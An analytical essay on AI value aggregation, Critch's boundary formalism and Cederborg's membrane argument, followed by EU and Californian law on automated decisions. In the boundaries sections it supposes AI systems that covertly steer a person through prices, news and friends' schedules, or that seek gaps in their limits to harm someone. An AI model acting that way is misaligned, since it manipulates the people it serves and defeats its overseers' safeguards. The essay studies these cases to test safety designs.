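Chang is answering the philosopher R. M. Hare, who defended counting every desire. Hare accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that ordinary moral principles needn't cover far-fetched cases. Chang replies that the desire needn't be unusually intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims. A ratio of millions to one is easy to imagine for an AI that takes its goals from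 eight billion people.

Open malice is probably a smaller problem than envy and pride, which Russell considers far more common. They have much the same effect in his model. Suppose a neighbour's utility is his own well-being minus the amount by which Bob's exceeds it:

$$w_N - (w_B - w_N) = 2w_N - w_B$$

Halving this doesn't change how the neighbour ranks outcomes, and it gives a coefficient of −0.5 on Bob's well-being, as in the first row of the table. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

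### Reasons for leaving preferences out

Russell takes his main argument from the economist John Harsanyi, whose essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* appears in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone. In his view, goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice, so his hostile preferences shouldn't count. His other preferences still do, so Bob's neighbours would keep their full say about drains and street lighting.

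The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about what I do or get, from *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. In the example from the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, my wish to be rich counts and so does yours, but my wish that you be poor doesn't. Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. In the table, counting the preferences of three fond neighbours turns Bob's loss of 4 into a loss of 10, and counting those of three hostile neighbours turns it into a gain. Dworkin objected that a person's chances then depend on how much other people like or respect him.

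The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that excluding these preferences is undercounting, because a man whose strongest wish is about Bob loses part of his vote, while a man who cares only about himself keeps all of his. Dworkin answered that "double counting" only summarised his argument, which is that a utilitarian can't stay neutral about a theory that contradicts her own. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, whereas a Nazi wants some people's preferences to count for less because of who they are.

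Chang finds no strict contradiction here, since a utilitarian can think a theory false and still count the wishes of those who believe it. But the utilitarian's policies would then depend on which false theories happened to be popular. Dworkin's argument also doesn't cover people who have no theory and simply dislike Bob, or who sympathise more readily with people like themselves. Chang would exclude their preferences too, because unequal concern for others conflicts with the equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive.

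Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, sees this kind of filtering as an alternative to individual rights. People tend to respond to sadistic or meddlesome preferences by giving up on utility and demanding guaranteed rights. Goodin thinks this is premature, because a bare ranking doesn't show why somebody wants something, and once the reasons are known, it may be possible to clean up the preferences before adding them together.

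This approach avoids the cycles behind Sen's theorem, because a sum of points always produces a ranking. Chang would apply the filter only when people disagree and let their full preferences decide when they are unanimous, so that the AI never chooses something everyone likes less than an alternative. Prude would then get the book, as he and Lewd both prefer. In a town of thousands, this exception would rarely matter, because somebody would nearly always disagree.

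### Kindly meddling

Filtering out malicious preferences wouldn't protect Dave from people who only want to improve him, or Ruth from neighbours who think the walking group would be good for her.

Under Julian Blau's definition of meddling, developed for Sen's problem, a person can meddle without malice. In his example with four options, the first man ranks his own pair, *x* and *y*, between the other man's pair, *w* and *z*. Any points that fit this ranking put a wider gap between *w* and *z* than between *x* and *y*, so he must care more about the other man's matter than about his own. The second man meddles in the same way. When two people each have one protected pair, their rights can conflict with their unanimous wishes only if both meddle.

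This definition doesn't help Ruth either. Her three hundred neighbours each care far more about their own mornings than about hers, so none of them is a meddler in Blau's sense, but they still outvote her because there are so many of them.

Defenders of Russell's model have a better answer in Harsanyi's principle of *preference autonomy*, which holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. If Ruth's well-being is measured by that test and the nudges lower it by 4 points, then a neighbour who cares about her with a coefficient of +0.5 loses 2 points. He may ask for the nudges, but he is mistaken about what would make her better off, and an AI that knew this would count his affection for her against the nudges. Russell doubts that well-meant nudges respect preference autonomy, because each one relies on a particular definition of a better life.

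But some neighbours may want Ruth to live respectably whether or not it makes her better off. No multiple of her well-being can represent that wish, so the designers would need a separate rule for it, such as Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

Harsanyi's test also leaves room for paternalism, because he measured welfare by a person's *true* preferences, which are extrapolated. If the AI wrongly concluded that Ruth's true preference is to join the walking group, her neighbours' affection would magnify the error. If three hundred neighbours each give her well-being a weight of +0.1, and she gives it a weight of 1, its total weight is 31. An error of one point about what is good for her then becomes an error of 31 points in the total.

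### Love and justice

Dworkin's wider filter stops well-meant meddling, but it also removes preferences that most people would want an AI to take seriously. Suppose a mother would gladly give her son money, losing 5 points of her own well-being so that he could gain 4. Her coefficient for him is 1.5, so his gain is worth 6 points to her, more than the 5 she loses. An AI that counts only each person's own well-being would calculate a net loss of 1 point and favor her keeping the money.

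Chang raises a similar objection using an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Dworkin said that even this preference shouldn't count, because it depends on a view about what other people should have. A planner who followed him would have to treat the ascetic's habits as a distortion and try to correct them. Chang would count moral and altruistic preferences when they concern a person's own conduct, but not when they concern how others should live. This rule would count the mother's gift in full but exclude her wish that the town give her son a job.

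That may sound harsh, but the son's own wish for a job is already in the total. Suppose two patients want the same clinic appointment. One has forty relatives who each care about him with a coefficient of 0.1, so his well-being has a weight of 5. The other has nobody, so his has a weight of 1. If the AI counts affection, the friendless patient loses the appointment even if it would do him four times as much good. Harsanyi originally kept altruistic preferences in the sum, but he later accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences.

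Counting affection can also put kind people at a disadvantage. If Bob cares about Alice and she doesn't care about him, her well-being weighs more than his, and the AI gives her more. Russell acknowledges that this may look unfair, but replies that in the simple model Bob would be content and would even resist attempts to give him some of Alice's share. He suggests that anyone who finds this unrealistic imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

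The same defence works for some concerns about justice. The total may exclude a campaigner's wish for better prisons, but it still includes the prisoners' own wishes. The defence fails for anyone whose welfare the AI doesn't count directly. If the total includes only living humans, then animals and future generations depend entirely on other people's concern for them, and Dworkin's filter would remove that concern.

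### The designers' judgment

Russell describes the exclusion of malice as the designers putting "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". Neither Bob nor Ruth has any control over this exclusion. If the designers classify a preference wrongly, the person it concerns has no way to object.

Many preferences are hard to classify, such as the wish of the man across the road not to see Ruth's dressing gown from his kitchen. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified which "goods" personal preferences are about, and suggests Dworkin may have meant sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, the filter removes the wishes of neighbours who only know about the dressing gown, but keeps those of everyone who can see it.

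Mixed motives are even harder to handle. Suppose Alice either cares about Bob with a coefficient of 0.6 but envies him enough to subtract 0.4, or simply cares about him with a coefficient of 0.2. She would behave the same way towards him in both cases. An AI that removes envy should treat her as caring three times as much in the first case as in the second, but it needs a way to tell the cases apart. Russell admits this difficulty, and also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem. In his slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he more bluntly proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy.

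Designers could reply with an argument that Chang attributes to Goodin. On this argument, the decision to add up people's preferences itself limits which preferences can count, so the designers needn't rely on their own tastes. But Harsanyi, Dworkin and Chang all appealed to the ideals behind utilitarianism and still drew the line in different places. In 1982 Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences. Dworkin excluded the ascetic's preference about his own dinner, while Chang counted it. Designers would have to choose among these filters.

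Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI with negotiated norms instead of preferences. They criticise current training for confusing people's judgments about a particular norm with their overall preferences. Ruth's neighbour, for example, might prefer her to be dressed by eight and still agree that a town assistant should not arrange it. If the designers asked him only whether the assistant should arrange it, they might not need to filter his answer.

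### A filter set by the person herself

The designers could instead let each person decide which of other people's preferences about her to count. Ruth might admit her sister's wishes about her health and exclude everyone's wishes about her mornings. The excluded wishes would have no effect, however many people held them and whether those people were malicious, fussy or kind. Unlike a filter set by the designers, this would give her influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, which is what Cederborg asks for. Everyone could use such a filter at once without creating a cycle, because the AI would still be adding up a single set of numbers.

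People would have an incentive to abuse it, though. Bob could exclude everyone who dislikes him and admit everyone who likes him. If forty relatives each added 0.1, his weight would rise from 1 to 5, and he would move ahead of the friendless patient at the clinic. To prevent this, the designers could fix the total weight of each person's well-being at 1. Ruth's sister could then influence what the AI did for Ruth without moving her up the queue.

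Such a filter is also weaker than a veto. Suppose a neighbour who bears Bob no ill will wants to park his car in Bob's garden, which would raise the neighbour's well-being by 5 points and lower Bob's by 4. Bob can exclude this preference and keep his garden if it counts as a preference about what he has. If it counts only as a preference about the neighbour's parking, Bob can't exclude it, and the AI lets the neighbour park there. The designers would still have to decide how to classify the preference.

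## Boundaries: limiting what an AI may do to a person

Some alignment researchers hope to protect people from powerful AI by drawing a line around each person, called a *boundary* or *membrane*, and forbidding the AI to cross it without consent. Similarly, a rule against entering Bob's garden would keep his neighbour's car out, however much the neighbour wanted to park there and whatever kind of preference that was. The AI could have any goal for Ruth, as long as it respected her boundary.

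### What counts as a boundary

Andrew Critch, who has written a series of forum posts on the subject, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. AI Alignment Forum's *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* lists his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Not every constraint or social norm counts, according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, so a town rule against remarks about Ruth's dressing gown isn't a boundary in his sense.

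*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses a plan to find the important boundaries in the world, above all those around people, and protect them. Lakin suggests that this would provide much, but not all, of what people mean by AI safety. According to *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, davidad (a researcher's pen name) proposed a "night watchman" in 2022, a single dominant AI whose only function would be to guarantee its citizens a baseline of security. It might do this by minimising the number of boundary violations.

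An AI that minimises boundary violations would commit one to prevent more than one. If Bill plans to break into two houses tonight, it would break into Bill's own house to stop him. An AI that only had to respect boundaries itself would stay out of Bill's house and let both break-ins happen.

Even a perfect watchman would leave people exposed to some dangers. In a passage quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, davidad expects that such a system could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer. Cancer grows inside the boundary, so a policy of stopping it would conflict with leaving the boundary intact. A patient could presumably still let a surgeon in, so the rules about consent matter.

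### The formal definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its insides, or *viscera*, from everything else. The system affects the world through the boundary's active side, and the world affects the system through the passive side. The viscera and boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

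He divides the complete state of the world at time *t* into four parts, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

$$W_t = (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t)$$

For Ruth, *V* is her viscera, including her thoughts. *A* is the active boundary, roughly what she says and does, and *P* is the passive boundary, roughly what she perceives. *E* is the environment, which includes the AI.

In the ideal case, as *agent membranes and causal distance* explains, all influence between a person and her environment passes through the boundary. Critch measures how far reality falls short of this using *conditional mutual information*. This is how much one thing tells you about another when you already know a third, and it is usually measured in bits. He defines two kinds of leak:

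$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{\phi}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) = \mathrm{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{\phi}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Here φ gives the probability of each possible history of the world, and Agg combines the moments in a history, for example by taking the average or the maximum. *Infiltration* is how much you can learn from the environment about Ruth's next thoughts and actions when you already know what she is thinking, doing and perceiving. *Exfiltration* is how much you can learn from her thoughts about what happens next outside her mind when you already know her actions, her perceptions and the environment. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* links exfiltration to privacy and mind-reading.

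Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin each night, and on heads it gets Ruth up by eight. In one version, it sends a radio signal to an implant in her brain. Nothing she thinks, does or perceives beforehand gives any hint of the toss, but the toss determines what happens inside her, so infiltration at that moment is 1 bit, the entire result of the toss. In another version, on heads the AI sends her a letter about an early appointment, and she always goes. If you know that she has read the letter, knowing the toss adds no information, so infiltration is 0. She gets up on heads in both versions, which shows that the formula measures the route an influence takes rather than its strength.

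The result also depends on φ. If the AI stopped tossing the coin and activated the implant every night, its signal would never vary and so would carry no information. Infiltration would fall to 0, and getting up at eight would look like Ruth's own habit. To catch this, designers would have to ask what she would have done if the AI had acted differently, which the formula alone doesn't capture.

### How consent opens a boundary

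Critch describes how a person behaves with a *decision rule*:

$$r: V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A)$$

The rule takes Ruth's viscera, actions and perceptions at one moment and gives the probabilities of her viscera and actions at the next. The rule doesn't include the environment, so it can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

Living things sometimes let others in. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. If Alex opens up without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Similarly, a burglar violates Ruth's boundary, but a plumber she lets in only crosses it.

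This account of consent is minimal. Ruth consents if her decision rule produces a yes from what she has perceived, even if she was poorly informed or someone had spent months trying to influence her.

### Prices, news and company

Suppose the designers draw Ruth's boundary around her body, house, garden and savings, and the town's AI may not alter any of these without her consent. It still wants her dressed by eight. It controls the price of coal, edits the local news and draws up work rotas, so it makes three changes:

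- Coal now costs £30 a bag instead of £10 for anyone who collects it after eight. Ruth still has her £1,200, but at the hours she keeps it buys 40 bags instead of 120.
- The news carries more stories about the good health of early risers.
- The friend who used to drop in at eleven now works until evening and is free only before eight.

In Critch's terms, all three changes take place in *E*. Ruth perceives them in *P*, thinks them over in *V*, and then acts. Once you know what she has perceived, knowing the AI's plans doesn't help you predict what she will do next, so infiltration is 0. Exfiltration is also 0 if the AI learns about her habits only by watching what she does. Her decision rule works normally throughout. By autumn she is dressed by eight every day, and the AI has never crossed her boundary.

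A defender of boundaries could answer that such changes are part of ordinary life. Shops raise prices, newspapers choose stories and friends change shifts, and nobody thinks that Ruth's rights are at stake. That is true of each change by itself, but these changes are troubling because one system makes all of them to get her to live differently, and it can keep adding more until she does.

### Cederborg's extended membrane

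Cederborg built a general argument on this weakness in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (September 2024). He considers an AI that acts on its own, can think of things no human would, and takes its goal entirely from billions of people. The AI treats them all by the same rules, and everyone gets the same kind of membrane.

He begins with an extremely strict membrane. The AI may do nothing that affects what Steve does or experiences, and it gets no information from inside him. It could still create minds that Steve would care about and hurt them without him finding out. It wouldn't need to look inside Steve to choose them. Bob wants to hurt Steve and knew him before the AI existed, so he could already know what kind of minds to create.

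This plainly harms the new minds, but some philosophers would deny that it harms Steve, since nothing in his experience changes. The argument doesn't depend on this example, because under a less strict membrane the AI could make Steve miserable in ways he would notice, through the prices he pays and the company he keeps.

Designers could patch any of these holes once they saw it, but a clever AI would find others. Cederborg compares the task to keeping such an AI locked in a box that humans have built. Making the AI care about membranes wouldn't solve the problem either. An AI that sincerely wants never to pierce Steve's membrane can also want him to suffer, and it can satisfy both wants if there are ways to make him suffer from outside.

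Cederborg concludes that reliable protection has to stop the AI from wanting to hurt Steve. A membrane can't do that if the AI acquires its preferences about Steve through a process outside the membrane. He therefore says that a formalism has the *extended membrane* feature if and only if it extends Steve's membrane to cover the decision about which preferences referring to Steve a clever AI will adopt. He named essentially this idea SPADI four months later.

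As with SPADI, he considers the feature necessary but not sufficient. An AI with no ill will towards Steve might still treat a historical monument in a way that Steve can't bear. The feature is useful mainly for ruling designs out. To explain this kind of test, he imagines a fanatic who demands that any AI punish nearly everyone. The fanatic would reject any safe design, so his approval would be enough to rule a design out. But the fanatic would also reject an AI that tortured everybody, including people he thinks innocent, so his disapproval does very little to show that a design is safe.

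The argument is weakest where it concludes that preventing hostility requires giving Steve's own membrane control of the decision, since a filter like Russell's might also keep hostile preferences out. Cederborg's claim holds for a membrane that has to protect Steve without such a filter. It also assumes that the membrane must protect him against attacks no human could foresee. People who would settle for less protection might accept an ordinary membrane.

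### Could the extension be formalised?

Cederborg doesn't offer a formal version of his feature, but Critch's symbols suggest one. Critch allows divisions of the world that don't match physical regions, so a part of the AI's own state could count as belonging to Steve. Let *D* be the record of which preferences about Steve the AI has adopted, and treat it as part of his active boundary. Low infiltration would then require

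$$\mathrm{Mut}_{\phi}\big(D_{t+1};\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \approx 0$$

This means that if you know Steve's own state and what he has perceived, also knowing other people's wishes barely helps you predict which preferences about him the AI will adopt next. Bob could still try to persuade Steve, but he couldn't change the AI's preferences about Steve without influencing Steve first.

This condition isn't enough by itself, for the same reason that an always-on implant goes undetected. If the AI would hate Steve in every possible history, *D* would never vary, and the formula would give 0. The condition keeps other people out of the decision but doesn't give Steve control over it, so designers would also have to require that *D* change when his wishes do.

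### Drawing the line wider

Ruth's boundary could include the coal prices, but the coal merchant's livelihood depends on the same prices, so they would belong inside his boundary too. The AI would then need both people's consent to change them. Cederborg uses the monument to make the same point, that if everyone's membrane covers everything they care about, the membranes overlap and people's claims contradict each other.

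Designers could try a narrower rule, such as forbidding the AI to change prices *in order to* change Ruth. This would leave the merchant free to respond to a coal shortage. But enforcing it requires knowing why the AI raised a price, which makes it a rule about the AI's goals. Requiring the same price for everyone at any given hour would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help Ruth, because the AI already charges everyone more after eight and she gets up late.

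Boundaries could also be useful before the AI has a goal. Cederborg reports that Critch's posts suggest a boundary-based fallback for negotiations that billions of people could be considered to have agreed to without discussing it. Cederborg objects that two fanatics who regard each other as heretics would never accept the same fallback.

He is probably right about the fanatics, but a fallback can work without everyone's approval. In the ten-person parliament, the lottery left each of the nine expecting −91 if the talks with Bill failed. Suppose that failed talks instead left all ten at 0, each protected by a boundary. None of the nine would then accept a deal that left them below 0, whatever Bill threatened. If every deal needed his agreement, he could still keep them at 0 out of spite, but 0 is much better than −91.

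### Whether limits are easier to check

A simple limit on actions seems easier to check than a goal. Ruth can see whether a machine has come through her gate, and she can show a court the tracks, but she has no comparable way to see how the AI ranks "Ruth dressed by eight". Critch offers a related reason to prefer boundaries. He speculates that different parties may agree more easily on preferences stated in terms of causation and mutual information than on more idiosyncratic ones, because those concepts mean much the same to everyone. He suspects that there is a theorem behind this.

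But his formal measure is far harder to check than a gate. It requires a complete description of the world and a probability for every possible history. Inspectors would have to use a simplified model, and the AI might find harms that the simplification leaves out.

As of 2026, this work consists mainly of definitions and arguments. Critch has given precise formulas for infiltration and exfiltration, but there is no agreed way to choose φ, and the theorem he hopes for remains a conjecture. No published experiment seems to have required an AI system to keep infiltration around a real person below some limit. It is also still a hypothesis that a modest set of such rules would make humanity's survival very likely. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* disputes it, arguing that no finite set of rules would ensure survival and that following such a set could even lead to a dystopia.

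### Using both

One commenter on Cederborg's post proposed preventing this kind of AI for as long as possible by giving a democratic world government powerful AI tools to block anything more dangerous. Cederborg agreed that prevention should come first, but described how it could fail. In this scenario, a man called Bob gains control of such tools and decides to launch an AI that acts on its own. He knows that its goal may have a hidden flaw, so he adds a membrane as a precaution. If the membrane is flawed too, the AI could respect everyone's membrane while trying to hurt them.

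Bob's plan to use two kinds of protection is still sensible, because each makes up for some of what the other lacks. Suppose the designers' limits block 999 out of 1,000 equally likely ways of harming Ruth. An AI that has nothing against her but stumbles into one of them by accident would get past the limits one time in 1,000. An AI that wants to harm her will look for the one way that remains. Ruth's influence over its preferences about her could remove its reason to look, and the limits would then mostly have to prevent accidents such as a flooded garden.

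But an AI can also look for gaps without having any preference about Ruth. If it wants the bricks in her house for a monument, it may search just as hard for a way to get them, perhaps by raising the price of coal until she sells.

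## Data-protection law: the right to object to automated decisions

Courts enforce some individual rights over automated systems, though nobody yet enforces a boundary around a person against an AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people object to some uses of their data and restricts decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. It binds the *controller*, the company or public body that decides why and how to use someone's data. These rights are the closest thing in force to an individual say, although they concern a system's data and actions more than its goals.

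### The right to object

Articles 21 and 22 make up the part of the GDPR called *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*. Under Article 21, a person can object when a controller uses her data for a public task or for its own *legitimate interests*, a legal ground that can cover fraud prevention, for example. She has to give reasons relating to her own situation. The controller must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or it needs the data for a legal claim. Article 21 doesn't give her this right when the controller relies on a contract with her, a legal duty or her consent, though she can withdraw consent at any time.

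A person has a veto only over the use of her data for direct marketing. If she objects to that use, the controller has to stop, even if she gives no reason and however much money it would lose.

Suppose Ruth's town runs its AI as a public task. She could object to the AI using her data to get her up earlier, and the town would have to show compelling grounds to continue. Three hundred faint preferences about a dressing gown probably wouldn't qualify, so Article 21 would protect her better than adding up utilities. But the AI could still get her up earlier without using her data, by scheduling every signed-for parcel on her street for eight o'clock.

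### Decisions without a human

Article 22, which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The decision must come solely from automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her to a similar degree. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A controller can still make such a decision in three cases:

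- It is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The last paragraph of the article, in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

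Article 22 would do little for Ruth. The AI schedules her parcels and clinic appointments without human involvement, but a court would be unlikely to find that an eight o'clock delivery affects her as seriously as a refused loan. The article applies to decisions one at a time, and none of the AI's nudges is significant enough on its own to qualify.

The GDPR doesn't define human intervention. Companies could avoid Article 22 by hiring a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends, if that counted as human intervention. The EU's data-protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

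A Dutch court applied this when four drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The UK has since added a similar test to its own version of the law. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, covers whether there was "meaningful human involvement" and how far the decision rested on profiling.

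### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank had refused OQ a loan on the basis of her score. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about the score and erase some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

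SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but claimed to have decided nothing. If the Court had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to turn to, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score was calculated. Instead, the Court treated the score itself as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which helps people who never find out that a computer assessed them.

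TLT's *SCHUFA case* explains that scoring agencies now fall under Article 22 when lenders rely heavily on their scores. The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists what the German court still had to settle, including whether the score had determined the refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied. The Court set no numerical threshold for how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score. The German court had said that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. If a bank instead turned down 60% of applicants with low scores, it would be much less clear who had made the decision.

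### One refused applicant

The case of a woman known as CK shows how long it can take to get even an explanation. The company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had assessed her credit.

1. A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed D&B's automated check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)* notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.
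2. CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority. It ordered D&B to explain how the process worked, as Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* recounts.
3. D&B challenged the order in court. The court found that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.
4. D&B still gave only a limited explanation. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's order, to act. The city refused because it thought D&B had told her enough.
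5. CK took the city to another court, which referred the matter to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU answered in February 2025.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that D&B must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and D&B does not have to disclose its algorithm. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), emphasises that the explanation must allow her to understand and challenge the decision.

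A company can't withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an *in camera* proceeding, in which the judges can examine the material in private.

The ruling sent CK back to the Vienna court. Even a complete explanation wouldn't oblige the operator to give her a phone contract. She could use the explanation to correct wrong data, contest the decision or claim compensation for any damage she could prove. Her payments under the contract would have come to €360 over the three years the CJEU took, probably less than a lawyer would charge for a few hours.

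### Enforcing the rights

Complaining to a data-protection authority is free. The authority can order a controller to change what it does, and it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights. A person who disagrees with the authority's decision can challenge it in court, and she can also sue the controller directly. Fines don't compensate her, so she has to claim compensation separately.

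She can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, and EU law also lets approved organisations bring collective actions. This matters because someone with €360 at stake would rarely go to court alone. Cases can still take years, even for organisations. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles*, an interview with the digital rights network EDRi, describes how the privacy organisation noyb fought Ireland's data-protection authority for ten years before Meta received a €1.2 billion fine in 2023. That case was about sending data to the United States, not automated decisions, but it depended on the same system of regulators and courts.

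People also need evidence to contest a decision, and the company usually has it. Six other Uber drivers went to court to find out how the platform used their data in matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of that data and explain certain automated decisions. It ordered the same of Uber's rival Ola in a similar case.

There seems to be no EU-wide count of how often people invoke Article 22, or how often a human reviewer changes the outcome. CK and the Uber drivers are known because they pursued their complaints, so their cases are weak evidence of how a typical refused applicant fares.

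### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, if a company claims that a contract requires it to automate a decision, that justification may fail if a human could have decided equally well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

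Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to past workplace cases, including the Uber ones. They concluded that Uber could more easily have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary, even though a person could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects more generally, in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation can become lawful because the business model relies on it.

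The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, resisted the new structure. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's April paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but added a *recital*, an explanatory passage that guides courts, under which a company needn't show that only a computer could make the decision. Under the recital in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The recital could give Uber much of what the Commission intended even if the article itself stayed the same.

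The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament still had no position then, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The two institutions must negotiate a final text before the law changes, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

The package could also make evidence harder to get. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec warn that an employer might refuse a worker's request for data by arguing that she wants it for an employment dispute. Some governments wanted companies to be able to refuse requests they had reasonable grounds to think abusive. In June the Council presidency opposed this because it would affect people's use of their rights (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026),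 the October text requires a company to show that the requester had abusive intent, as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

In another part of the package, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right for people to object to developers using their data to train AI. In April the presidency dropped the whole article, partly because such a right might be technically difficult to implement. The Council brought the article back in October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the new version refers to Article 21, which critics say adds no protection because Article 21 would apply anyway. A controller with compelling grounds can override an ordinary Article 21 objection, so people would have less control than under an unconditional right.

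### California and the EU AI Act

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation.

| | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, and a chance to contest |
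| California | Those about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare, made without real human involvement | An explanation, and either an opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful ones based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI, even if a human decides | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

California defines human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But a business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. It can also refuse for some decisions about hiring, work allocation and pay, if the technology works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce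 the rules, and people can't sue under them. The rules might not help CK, because a phone contract probably isn't on California's list of covered decisions.

Article 86 would cover more cases than Article 22 in one respect, because a company can't avoid it by adding a human to the decision process. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the duty to explain falls only on the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses the AI system, and only for its own decisions. If D&B ran the system and the phone operator made the decision, each might say the other was responsible, as SCHUFA and the bank could have done before the Court's ruling.

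Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems like these, and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 isn't one of those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to use before the postponed rules take effect.

### What the rights leave alone

Suppose a phone operator makes €40 from each customer who pays and loses €200 on each one who defaults. An applicant lives in a postcode where 100 of the operator's 500 earlier customers defaulted, so the operator puts her chance of defaulting at 20%. Its expected profit from her is

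$$0.8 \times 40 - 0.2 \times 200 = -8$$

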